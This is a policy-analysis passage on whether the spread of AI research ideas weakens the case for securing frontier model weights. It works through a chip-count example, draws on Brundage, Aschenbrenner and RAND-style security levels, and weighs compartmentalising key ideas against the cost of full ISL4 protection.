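The claim that ideas leak anyway is a good reason to relax weight security only against thieves who could use those ideas to build an equal model about as quickly as the original developer. A very strong rival can meet that condition. If it learns every idea immediately, has as many chips and starts training on the same day, it finishes when the developer does and gains little from stealing the weights.

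A rival with fewer chips gains more from stealing the weights. Suppose the developer trains its model in 90 days on 54,000 chips. A rival that knows everything the developer knows but has 18,000 chips would need 270 days to train the same model. Stealing the weights would give it the model six months sooner and leave its chips free for other work. Export controls on chips therefore increase what such a rival can gain from theft, even if they do nothing to stop ideas from spreading.

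Leaked ideas can also make stolen weights more useful. Google's argument that a thief would lack its research tools and working methods is weaker if departing staff take knowledge of these with them. Brundage notes that algorithmic secrets are valuable because they help people make better weights or use existing ones more effectively. A company that expects its ideas to leak may therefore have more reason to protect the models those ideas would improve.

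Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, which is one reason to protect both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues design their insight levels as additions to RAND's weight levels, so a company that wants to protect its ideas starts with suitable protection for its weights.

A company can guard its weights more closely than its ideas. The study says it might reasonably choose the fourth level for weights and only the second for ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The lower level for ideas would avoid the most disruptive limits on research. This approach also fits Brundage's view that weights are easier to guard than ideas. If ideas are very hard to protect, a limited security budget may do more good spent on weights.

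Aschenbrenner's point about timing is a reason not to always choose that split. A company that hasn't yet built its most dangerous model may already have the idea that will make it possible, and it can't take that idea back once it leaks. It could put the few people who know the details into a strict compartment for a year or two and leave most of its research open to colleagues. This would burden the company much less than moving all of it to ISL4.

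Many of the cheaper measures, such as access logs, background checks and programmes to detect dishonest employees, protect both training recipes and weights. They also work mainly against criminals and insiders, few of whom could train a frontier model from a leaked idea. The spread of ideas is therefore a poor reason to drop these measures. It is a better reason to question the most expensive defences against large states and rival developers, provided they could soon train the model themselves.
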